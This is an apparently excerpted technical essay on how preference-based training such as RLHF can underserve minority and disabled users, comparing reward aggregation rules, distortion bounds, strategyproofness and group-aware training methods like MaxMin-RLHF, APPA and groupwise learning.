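Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap as the reward it would get from a model trained only for that group, minus the reward it gets from the shared model. They proved that

$$\text{gap} \ge C\,\varepsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

where $C$ depends on the details of training and $\varepsilon_u$ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups, $\varepsilon_u$ is the difference between their probabilities of picking A. The minimum gap is therefore larger for a group that is small and has unusual preferences.

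Group size has only a modest effect in this formula. Shrinking a group from half the data to one eleventh raises the minimum by about 80%. The actual gap could be larger than the minimum, so Chakraborty and colleagues measured it in an experiment. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, then trained reward models on mixtures of the two groups' choices. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the answer the group had picked. The last column is calculated from their figures.

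| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average, groups weighted equally | Average, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so once the ratio reached 2:1, the model was already slightly worse than guessing for the minority. A developer could easily miss this, because if the test users had the same 10:1 mix as the raters, overall accuracy would look as good as it did with equal groups.

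The researchers then used these reward models to train a language model. At 10:1, GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's only 45% to 46% of the time in each of three pairs of groups. The training apparently made the model's answers worse for the minority. The test had only 50 prompts and no human raters, so the exact figures are uncertain.

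A group can lose out even when it is as large as the others. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model matched one group's choices 56.2% of the time and the other two groups' choices 41.2% and 40.3% of the time. Training separate models on clusters of similar ratings raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

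Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority, but the groups were the same size, so size can't explain its advantage. The single model also did worse than guessing overall, which suggests it was weak as well as unfair. The experiment is better evidence that averaging can hurt groups of equal size than of how much it would hurt real groups.

### Ninety users and ten

Suppose a company's assistant can send information in format A, a visual layout, or format B, structured text that a screen reader handles well. It has 100 users, ten of them blind. With invented numbers, their welfare is as follows:

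| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 90 sighted users | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each of 10 blind users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.91 |

B is slightly better on average and far better for the worst-off users. It ranks higher under the utilitarian sum, the priority view and maximin, so the company has no moral dilemma and only has to find out that B is better.

Whether comparisons reveal this depends on how reliably people pick the option that is better for them. The Bradley–Terry model can include this as a number, β, that multiplies the difference in welfare:

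$$P(\text{picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(w_A - w_B)}}$$

At β = 0 everyone chooses at random. As β rises, people pick the better option more and more reliably.

| β | Sighted users who pick A | Blind users who pick A | All comparisons that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 88.1% | Almost 0% | 79.3% |
| No random variation | 100% | 0% | 90% |

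B wins only if β is below about 1.2. Even at β = 1, its lead is so narrow that the company would need about 2.5 million comparisons to be reasonably confident of it.

More reliable raters make the outcome worse. When choices are erratic, people with little at stake split almost evenly, while people with a lot at stake still mostly choose the same way, so the totals partly reflect how strongly people prefer an option. When everyone reliably picks the option that is better for them, the totals reflect only how many people prefer each one, and someone who would lose 0.1 has as much influence as someone who would lose everything.

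Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. At β = 5, the company would see the same 56% if all 100 users gained about 0.05 from A, in which case A would be the right choice and would exclude nobody. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that identical comparison data can come from populations with very different welfare.

### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of error by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best available option's average welfare to that of the option a system learns to choose. In the example above, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.91/0.90, or about 1.01. The ratio can be much larger when the majority has little at stake. Suppose 81 users get 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while 19 blind users get nothing from A and 1 from B. At β = 5, A still wins 50.5% of comparisons, although average welfare is 0.19 under B and 0.081 under A, a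 ratio of 2.3.

Gölz and colleagues proved that when there are many possible answers and each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 10 at β = 20, however many raters take part. The proof uses a case in which a small minority would gain a great deal from one particular answer, and the majority would gain slightly more from any of the others. The groups are sized so that every comparison splits 50–50. The data therefore contain no sign of which answer the minority needs, and a method can only guess.

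For large β, RLHF's distortion can be about twice this limit, though it never exceeds the square of the formula, which is 6.4 at β = 5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always stays within the limit. It chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in comparisons. But with only two answers it picks the one that wins more often, so at β = 5 it would also choose format A and shut out the ten blind users.

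These guarantees for RLHF assume that training can move a model as far as the scores suggest. In practice, developers limit how far the model can move from its starting point, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. An example based on the proof shows why. Suppose β is 10 and a chatbot can reply with a diagram, a summary or an audio clip. Of 10,000 users, 9,998 get a utility of 1 from the diagram, 0.1 from the summary and nothing from the clip. The other two get 1 from the clip and nothing from the diagram or summary.

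If raters nearly always compare summaries and clips with diagrams, both lose almost every time. But clips win slightly more often, in about 2.5 comparisons per 10,000 against 2.2 for summaries, so they get a higher score. The higher score would be harmless if the chatbot could switch to diagrams. But if its starting model almost never draws them, training mainly shifts it from summaries to clips, which give users about one five-hundredth of the average welfare that summaries would. Training on pooled comparisons can therefore also favour a tiny group at the expense of a large one.

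Distortion in practice may be much lower than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning gave a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, and a version that tailors its answers to groups reduced this to 1.08. But few people have as much at stake in a choice of coffee as a blind user has in getting a readable document.

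Distortion compares averages, so a system with low distortion can also treat a minority badly. Format A shuts out every blind user, yet its ratio is 1.01, close to the best possible value of 1. The ratio also depends on where the welfare scale starts. If the sighted users' figures were 0.1 and 0 instead of 1 and 0.9, each person would gain or lose as much as before from a change of format, but the ratio would be 1.11.

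### What raters see and what they mean

The scores also depend on which answers are in the sample. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does. Under this voting rule, answers are ranked here by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 55 raters prefer a table and 45, many of whom use screen readers, prefer prose. If these are the only two answers, the table ranks first.

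A developer might then add a clumsier copy of the prose, which everyone likes less than the original but the 45 still prefer to the table. The table wins 55% of its comparisons. The original prose wins 45% of its comparisons with the table and all of its comparisons with the copy, an average of 72.5%, so it gets the highest score. A clumsy copy of the table would have helped the table instead. A developer could therefore favour either group by accident, by generating more drafts of one kind, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

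Sighted people's ratings are not a reliable substitute for blind people's. For *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people evaluate answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. The blind and low-vision evaluators rated extra details as less relevant than the sighted evaluators did, so a model trained on sighted people's ratings might give blind users more detail than they want.

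Blind raters also tended to find incorrect answers more plausible, unsurprisingly, since they couldn't check the photograph. Training only on their ratings could therefore reward convincing mistakes. It would be sensible for blind raters to judge which details are useful and for sighted raters to judge whether those details are true.

Professional standards don't replace blind people's ratings either. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) combined existing guidance and some new rules into a 45-rule standard for describing the visual content of university lectures. Four blind or low-vision raters then each judged 400 pairs of descriptions. They did not always prefer the descriptions that met the standard, and the mismatch was clearest for length. But the raters heard each description outside the lecture, and they might have judged length differently if long descriptions had overlapped with the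 lecturer's speech.

Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Raters may also mean different things by "helpful", such as informative or emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

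Removing inconsistent raters could improve the data, but it could also remove people whose needs vary from day to day. Keeping them could understate their needs, because the Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistency as a sign that little is at stake. Suppose the rating website works so badly with screen readers that half of the blind users' answers are random. At β = 5, they would pick B about 75% of the time, and the model would estimate their loss from A at about 0.2 instead of 1.

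### Asking for more information

Developers could learn more by collecting several comparisons from each person and recording which ones came from the same person. At β = 5, the company couldn't distinguish its 90 sighted and 10 blind users from 100 people who all slightly preferred A. If everyone compared the formats twice, with independent random variation, about 23% of the company's users would pick B both times, compared with 19% of the uniform group. The difference comes from the blind users, who almost always pick B.

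Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then apply any rule to those preferences, including one that favours the worst off. But the developer has to use the information about which comparisons came from the same person. RLHF usually pools all the comparisons without it, and Gölz and colleagues show that their limit still applies to RLHF when each rater makes several comparisons.

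Response times may also help show how strong a preference is, since people often decide faster when they care more. But if someone's screen reader has to read out both answers first, the delay would make a strong preference look weak.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes measuring how strongly people prefer one answer over another by asking how much they would pay for it. This separates mild preferences from strong ones, but the amount also depends on wealth. A blind user on a low income might offer £2 for a readable document while a rich colleague offers £20 for a prettier one.

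### Learning from what people do

A system could instead learn from people's behaviour. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person whose goals it isn't given and must infer from what the person does. Both are rewarded for the same outcome, so the person has good reason to make their goals clear.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance-game model to several people. Each person has a private reward function, which assigns a value to each situation. The machine observes everyone's actions, estimates their reward functions, and then maximises some combination of them. The designer chooses the combination, which could be the total (the utilitarian sum) or the reward of whoever does worst (maximin).

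When a machine serves several people, however, each has a reason to mislead it. Suppose a meeting assistant reads its updates aloud to two people at the average of the speeds they choose on their own devices. One needs normal speed, 1.0, to follow, and the other likes 1.6. If both choose honestly, the assistant speaks at 1.3, which suits neither. The faster listener can raise the average to 1.6 by choosing 2.2.

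The slower listener could retaliate by choosing the lowest speed available. If that is 0.5 and the highest is 3.0, the faster listener can choose 2.7 and get 1.6 again. In this case, exaggeration benefits the person with more room to exaggerate rather than the person with the greater need.

A second paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that a common method of learning from behaviour is open to the same trick, because it matches the average of what people demonstrate. A computer can quickly work out which false demonstration would most benefit the person giving it. Fickinger and colleagues compare such manipulation to what happened to Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, and within a day it was making racist comments.

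### Gibbard's theorem

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that in most cases no rule can ensure that nobody benefits from exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues apply his result to machines that learn from several people. A rule is "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. If people may have any preferences, a rule that doesn't use chance can be straightforward only if it allows at most two outcomes or lets one person decide. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance, which can be straightforward only if they are lotteries over rules of similarly limited kinds.

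With only formats A and B to choose between, a majority vote is straightforward, meaning that no one gains by misreporting what they want. But it would choose A by 90 votes to 10. Giving extra weight to anyone who reported a large loss would tempt everyone who wanted A to report one too. A straightforward rule therefore can't take account of how strongly people say they need something, which is what the company wants to know.

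Designers can avoid Gibbard's result if preferences have a simple structure. Suppose five listeners want speeds of 1.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.7, and each is happier the closer the speed is to their favourite. If the assistant uses the median, 1.6, nobody gains by exaggerating.

Researchers have tried something similar in preference training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a method as strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof way to estimate preferences. Medians disadvantage small groups, though. The listener who needs 1.0 gets 1.6, and would get the same if they needed 0.7.

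### Reading preferences from people's own work

People have less reason to mislead a machine when doing so would spoil something they care about. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues use this idea in a mechanism they call "collegial", in which people first do some work for their own benefit and the machine then infers their preferences from it. An employee who spends weeks adding captions to their own videos probably wants captions, since pretending would take so much work.

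Suppose the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, and a person's own work counts $\lambda$ times as much to them as the machine's later help. Someone who does anything other than their best work loses at least 1 unit of reward, which counts as a loss of $\lambda$. Misleading the machine can gain them at most $M$. Honesty is therefore the best strategy whenever

$$\lambda > M$$

Smaller values of $\lambda$ can help too. Fickinger and colleagues considered a vote among three people on three options, in which each person also benefits directly from the option they vote for. A third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote tactically when that direct benefit has no weight, but only a ninth do when it has as much weight as the outcome of the vote.

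Even when people act honestly, their behaviour may show only their favourite option, which can hide a good compromise. Suppose one participant gets 0.6 from constant spoken updates, 0.4 from updates during agreed pauses and nothing from silence. Another gets 0.6 from silence, 0.4 from updates during pauses and nothing from constant updates. Updates during pauses give the highest total, 0.8, but observing only what each participant does when left alone would never reveal this.

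Fickinger and colleagues suggest having the machine work with each person in turn and carry out only choices that the person hasn't made before, so that people also reveal their second and third choices. This would take patience, but a meeting assistant could do something similar by asking each participant for an acceptable alternative.

### When someone cannot do the task

Inferring people's preferences from their work is riskier when they differ in what they can do. In Fickinger and colleagues' model, everyone has the same set of possible actions, so the machine can't represent the difference between someone who doesn't want a result and someone who can't produce it.

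Suppose an office assistant learns how to prepare reports by watching employees prepare their own. A blind employee wants charts in her reports because her clients like them, but the charting software doesn't work with her screen reader, so she sends tables. The assistant initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that a chart is worth 1 to her and a table 0, or that she values them equally. If it assumes she could have made a chart, then with β = 5, an employee who wanted one would send a table only 0.7% of the time. After one report, the assistant puts the probability that she wants charts at 1.3%.

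If the model accounted for her being unable to make a chart, the same report would leave the probability at 50%. So the model can mistake inability for indifference, and it becomes more confident with every report she sends. If the assistant then has time to make charts for only some employees, it will leave her out, although she is the one who can't make her own.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error more generally in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap packet, and a robot infers that they like paying more. In simulations on small grids, the researchers varied the options a person really had and the options the robot assumed. Most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter, and the median loss was zero for every type of error.

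By far the largest losses came when the robot wrongly assumed the best option was within the person's reach and also didn't know about other options the person had. In the worst cases, it inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. A disabled employee could easily be in this position. The assistant sees only the table that the blind employee sent. She can't make a chart, and she may have chosen the table over recording a spoken summary with software the assistant can't see, because a table is closer to a chart.

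The collegial mechanism is least useful for people who can't do the task themselves. It keeps people honest by making their own work matter more to them than the machine's help, which is unlikely to happen when they get little from their own attempts and may gain a great deal from the machine. Other people can do the task but find it exhausting. If captioning a video takes a deaf employee an hour and a hearing colleague ten minutes, one captioned video from each looks like equal interest, although the deaf employee spent six times as long on it.

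Watching for longer wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational they are from behaviour without making normative assumptions. The tables raise a similar difficulty, because they fit an employee who dislikes charts, one who can't make them, and one who has stopped trying.

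The assistant could find out much more by removing the barrier, which it could do by making one chart, describing it to the employee in words, and asking whether she wants it in the report. Until then, it should not treat the missing charts as evidence about what she wants.

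## Training objectives that give each group weight

A company that knew exactly how much each user would gain from each option would still have to choose a training objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximize. Each objective contains a rule for weighing people against each other. In ordinary preference training, the rule is to rank answers by how often they win comparisons. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first reduce the raters' answers to a majority verdict, so a 56% majority counts the same as a unanimous one.

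In the earlier case of 90 sighted and ten blind users, the utilitarian sum, the priority view and maximin all favoured format B, the structured text, over format A, the visual layout. These rules no longer all agree if B suits sighted users badly. Suppose B is worth only 0.2 to each sighted user, down from 0.9. As before, A is worth 1 to each sighted user and nothing to each blind user, and B is worth 1 to each blind user.

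Total welfare is now 90 under A and 28 under B, so a company that maximises the sum should choose A. One version of the priority view adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare, which also favours A, by 90 to about 50. Under maximin, the company should choose B, because its worst-off users get 0.2 instead of nothing. Limited aggregation probably favours A, since a sighted user's loss of 0.8 seems comparable to a blind user's loss of 1.

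A language model doesn't have to use the same format every time, because it produces each kind of answer with some probability. If what matters is each user's average welfare over many documents, the best policy may be a mixture:

| What training maximises | If the company must pick one format | Share of documents in B if it can mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of everyone's welfare | A | 0% |
| Sum of square roots (a priority view) | A | 1.9% |
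| Product of everyone's welfare | B | 12.5% |
| Welfare of the worst-off group (maximin) | B | 55.6% |
| Average of the two groups' averages | B | 100% |

With a 55.6% share, every user gets an average of 0.56, which is much better for the worst off than using B all the time. It works like taking turns. Blind employees might not mind missing four newsletters in nine, but missing four safety notices in nine could seriously harm them.

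The last objective in the table gives each blind user nine times as much weight as each sighted user because there are fewer blind users. The result also depends on how the company draws the groups. If it splits the sighted users into two departments and averages over three groups, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.47, so A wins. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) notes that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

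### Training for the group doing worst

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, builds maximin into preference training. It looks for the model $\pi$ with the largest value of

$$\min_u F_u(\pi) - \kappa\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$ gets from the model's answers, $D$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty for moving. Nobody has to label the raters. The method works as follows:

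1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and sets up a reward model for each.
2. A program assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts all of that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters now in its group, and goes back to step 2 until the groups settle.
4. The language model writes answers, and each group's reward model scores them.
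5. Training pushes the language model towards answers that score well with whichever group has the lowest average.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat, and the lowest group may change each time.

Suppose the company's assistant starts by sending every document in format A. Blind users are doing worst, so training pushes the assistant towards format B. Once more than 55.6% of documents are in B, sighted users are doing worst, and training pushes the assistant back towards A.

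Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, a small, now very old model, which they trained to write film reviews. In their data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This shows that a single reward model can neglect a minority's preference even when it is easy to satisfy alongside the majority's.

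They then tested the method in their larger experiment, where GPT-4 was both rater and judge. The table shows each trained model's win rate against the original model for the three pairs of groups, with the majority's figure first. The evenly split data had no majority.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, raters split 10:1 | Single reward, raters split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% |
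| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |

In the first pair, the minority's win rate was 60.0% with MaxMin-RLHF and 45.1% with a single reward model trained on raters split ten to one, and the majority did no worse. But Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on evenly split raters, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Balancing the raters accounts for 46% to 80% of the minority's improvement, depending on the pair.

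MaxMin-RLHF still did better than the balanced single model for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. But a win rate measured on only 50 prompts can easily be off by 7 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that maximin training helps a minority more than recruiting enough raters from that minority would.

### Gentler ways to favour groups that lag behind

Because MaxMin-RLHF trains for one group at a time, it ignores what the other groups' scores could teach the model. A developer can instead listen to every group and give more weight to those doing badly. One family of rules, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the rewards $r_i$ of $N$ people or groups into

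$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

When $\alpha$ is very negative, the result is close to the lowest reward, as in maximin. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the result is close to the average, and when $\alpha$ is large and positive, it is close to the highest reward. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines how much priority the worst off get.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, replace this fixed setting with a weight for each group that changes during training. The weight depends on $h_g$, a running average of the group's recent rewards:

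$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

If two groups' rewards have recently averaged 0.6 and 0.8, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With these weights, APPA's version of the formula above counts a small gain for the group that is behind about 11 times as much as the same gain for the other. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, APPA uses a plain average. Each group can also keep its data private, because it sends the developer only scores.

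Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on three small models, which had to match the opinions of people in different countries or in different American demographic groups. The rewards measured how closely a model's answer to a survey question resembled each group's predicted answers. APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On the international survey, it had the highest average score and the highest worst-group score for all three models.

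APPA did less well on some of the American data. For the smallest model, training on the lowest reward gave a higher average than APPA on one task, 0.823 against 0.780. For another model, training on the lowest reward gave the worst-served group a score of 0.294 on a ranking task, against 0.285 with APPA.

More often, though, APPA did better for the worst-served group than training on the lowest reward, which is meant to help that group most. So a developer can't assume that a maximin objective will achieve its aim. Srewa and colleagues also describe averaging as biased towards majorities, but their average counts each group once, whatever its size. Their results don't show how APPA compares with an objective that counts each person once.

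A training objective can also help a group that lags behind by multiplying the groups' welfare instead of adding it. Economists call the result the Nash product. Doubling one group's welfare from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the product as much as doubling another's from 0.5 to 1. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the groups' welfare, so this is a form of the priority view.

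*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Nash product to make a model equally accurate for everyone. A model may adapt its tone to a particular group, but it shouldn't make more arithmetic mistakes for that group. During training, eight copies of the model answer the same question for people from different social groups. Another model points out where their answers disagree, and the copies try again, for up to four rounds. The training then favours answers that are correct, suit the user's preferred style and keep accuracy equal across groups. The training objective adds the logarithm of each group's total reward to the reward itself.

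TriAlign raised accuracy for the worst-served group on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, from 21.7% in the original model to 77.3%. Without the Nash term, accuracy for that group was 61.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the worst-served group's accuracy was 80.0% with the term and 71.3% without it. When users stated the style they wanted, however, MMLU-Pro accuracy varied more between groups under TriAlign than under several simpler methods, though TriAlign's average accuracy was higher.

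These results suggest that training can adapt an answer's style without making it less accurate, which matters for disabled users who get simplified answers after mentioning a screen reader. The results are less relevant to conflicts between users, since giving one user a correct answer doesn't disadvantage another.

The Nash product also has the technical weakness that it is zero if anyone's welfare is zero, however well everyone else does. Developers therefore add a small constant to each score, but the size of the constant can decide which option wins. If the company multiplies the welfare of all 100 users, adding 0.000001 to each favours format A, while adding 0.0000001 favours B. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each group once, in which case B wins with any positive constant.

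### Requiring equal treatment

Some developers might prefer to treat groups equally rather than favour the worst off. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict raters' choices while limiting how differently it treats groups. Training keeps raising the penalty for these differences as long as they exceed the limit.

They try three limits on the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. Under demographic parity, the average probability must be about the same for every group. Under equalised odds, it must be about the same for every group separately among the comparisons the model gets right and among those it gets wrong. The third, which they call counterfactual fairness, applies demographic parity among people who share a characteristic that may properly affect the answer, such as age.

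Choi and colleagues trained reward models on ratings from real people, then used them to choose answers in a test of social bias. Some of the test's questions can't be answered from the text given, and a biased model may fall back on stereotypes, including ones about disability. All three limits reduced bias on these questions for all three language models. The largest improvement came from demographic parity with Gemma-2-2B, whose bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 while its accuracy on these questions barely changed, from 63.9% to 63.2%. But the comparison was with the original language models, and a reward model trained on the same ratings without any limit might also have reduced the bias.

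Treating both groups equally doesn't settle the company's choice of format. Suppose every sighted rater picks A and every blind rater picks B, and let $p$ be the reward model's probability that A wins. The model gives probability $p$ to each sighted rater's choice and $1-p$ to each blind rater's. Ordinary training would set $p$ at 0.9. Exact parity requires $p = 1-p$, so both formats get the same score, and training wouldn't move the assistant away from whatever it was doing before.

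Parity also concerns how well the reward model predicts a group's choices, which says nothing about how badly off the group is.

Developers can also set a minimum for each protected group and maximise everyone's welfare within that limit, which expresses the sufficiency view mathematically. Brodkey and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Latham and Moharrami. If the company required an average of at least 0.5 for blind users, a figure it would still have to justify, it would send half its documents in format B, and sighted users would average 0.6.

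### Different answers for different groups

The company has no conflict to settle if it can send A to sighted users and B to blind ones. Groupwise learning, which Brodkey and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains a system to do this when people belong to several groups at once. One employee might be deaf, be over 60 and work from home. Training a separate model for every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

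Groupwise learning instead keeps one recommended mixture of answers and a weight for each group. A user gets a weighted blend of the mixtures for all the groups they belong to. After the user compares two answers, the system shifts those groups' mixtures towards the answer the user preferred, and gives more weight to any mixture that would have done better than the blend. The final system averages the blends from all training rounds.

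Brodkey and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this achieves the best possible limit on distortion for every group at once, measured against each group's own best single mixture. But the amount of data needed depends on the size of the smallest group. For the same precision, a group containing 1% of users requires about 100 times as many users in the training data as a group containing everyone, which is a serious obstacle for people with rare impairments.

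In the coffee experiment, groupwise learning scored 1.08 for the worst-served group and Nash learning scored 1.28, where lower is better. An untrained system that offered the four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so Nash learning, which learns a single mixture for the whole population, left that group worse off than no training.

In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and educational backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Groupwise learning scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36, where lower is better. The untrained system did far worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

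Groupwise learning compares each group with the best that group could get, so it doesn't give priority to the worst off. If every available answer served blind users badly, their distortion could still be close to 1. The system also has to know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and afterwards, so disabled users would have to disclose their disability or let the system infer it. Groupwise learning also can't help when everyone has to share one output.

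### Can pluralism settle a shared output?

Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how a model should respond to disagreement without averaging the different views into one. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims, using the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views people support, such as expanding the car-free area, expanding it with exemptions, or keeping the present access. Under steerable pluralism, it follows a perspective someone specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. If 50% of them want a broad expansion, the model recommends a broad expansion half the time.

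Overton pluralism may help residents understand each other, but it doesn't decide what happens to the street. Similarly, the meeting assistant could explain why one participant needs speech and another needs silence, but it would still have to speak or stay silent. Steerable pluralism works well when each person has their own device, but when people share one output, someone must first decide whose perspective the model should follow.

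Of the three, only distributional pluralism settles a conflict over a shared output by itself, and it does so by lottery. The company's assistant would use format A for 90% of documents and format B for 10%. This guarantees the minority its format some of the time, but the odds depend only on how many people prefer each format. Ten blind users who can't read A would therefore get B no more often than ten sighted users who mildly prefer it.

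A model can also match a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups are the same size, and an option has 80% support in one and 20% in the other. A model that reversed these figures would still predict the overall support of 50% exactly.

### Who is in which group?

All of these objectives except the plain sum over individuals depend heavily on which groups the developer recognises. Suppose the company applies maximin to its two departments of 50, and all ten blind employees work in one of them. Format A gives the departments averages of 1 and 0.8, while B gives them 0.2 and 0.36. The company would choose A, as maximin requires, and shut out every blind employee.

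MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups itself by looking for people who make similar choices, but the developer decides in advance how many groups it looks for. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, a search for two groups will probably find those. Blind raters spread across both would never appear as a group. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, the program sorted every rater correctly after four rounds, but there were only two groups and it had been set to look for two.

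Using smaller groups reduces this problem but makes it harder to distinguish a shared need from one person's taste. Deaf employees over 60, for example, may have needs that an average for all deaf employees hides, but a company may have only three such employees. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can produce false differences between groups that agree. Models' advice to autistic users had a similar problem, since it often changed on the basis of a stereotype.

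### Are the groups' scores comparable?

To find out which group is doing worst, a developer has to compare scores across groups. Reward models trained on comparisons don't put those scores on a common scale, because their predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

Suppose the sighted users' reward model gives 5 to format A and 1 to B, and the blind users' model gives 0 to A and 5 to B. Maximin favours B because its lower score is 1, while A's is 0. Adding 10 to both of the blind users' scores doesn't change their model's predictions, since B still leads by 5. But the blind users now seem to be doing well with either format, so maximin favours A. The comparisons can't show which set of scores is right.

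Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change which format wins under the utilitarian sum, because it raises both totals equally. The result does depend on the gap between each group's scores for the two formats, which erratic ratings can shrink. Under the Nash product, doubling all of one group's scores doesn't change which format wins, but adding a constant to them can.

A developer can put groups' scores on a common scale by measuring the same thing for every group. APPA, for example, scores each group from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answers match the group's survey answers. However, a mismatch about a favourite television channel may matter much less to people than one about healthcare.

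### When preferences stand in for needs

Suppose the blind employees have got used to asking colleagues to read documents aloud and rate format A at 0.3 instead of 0. Maximin now selects A, because its lowest score is higher than the 0.2 that sighted users get from B. The blind employees lose the accessible format because they have adapted to working without it, even though their needs haven't changed.

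Strong tastes can have the same effect. If five sighted employees hate the look of B so much that they rate it at −0.5, they become the worst-off group under B, and maximin again favours A. They resemble Cohen's Louis, who is miserable without plovers' eggs. Their ratings do less damage under a utilitarian sum, because five people can change the total only by a limited amount, but under maximin a few extreme ratings can decide the choice.

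The experiments above can't show how often this would happen, since most of them simulated the raters or their choices. For example, Nguyen and colleagues used imaginary users written by a language model, and Srewa and colleagues used a model's predictions of real survey answers.

None of these tests reports results from disabled raters. Nguyen and colleagues include disability among their 75 social groups, but cost limited their tests to six groups, defined by gender and social class. Choi and colleagues used real people's ratings, but disability appears only in their test questions. To learn whether any of these objectives helps blind users, a developer would have to run a new test with them.

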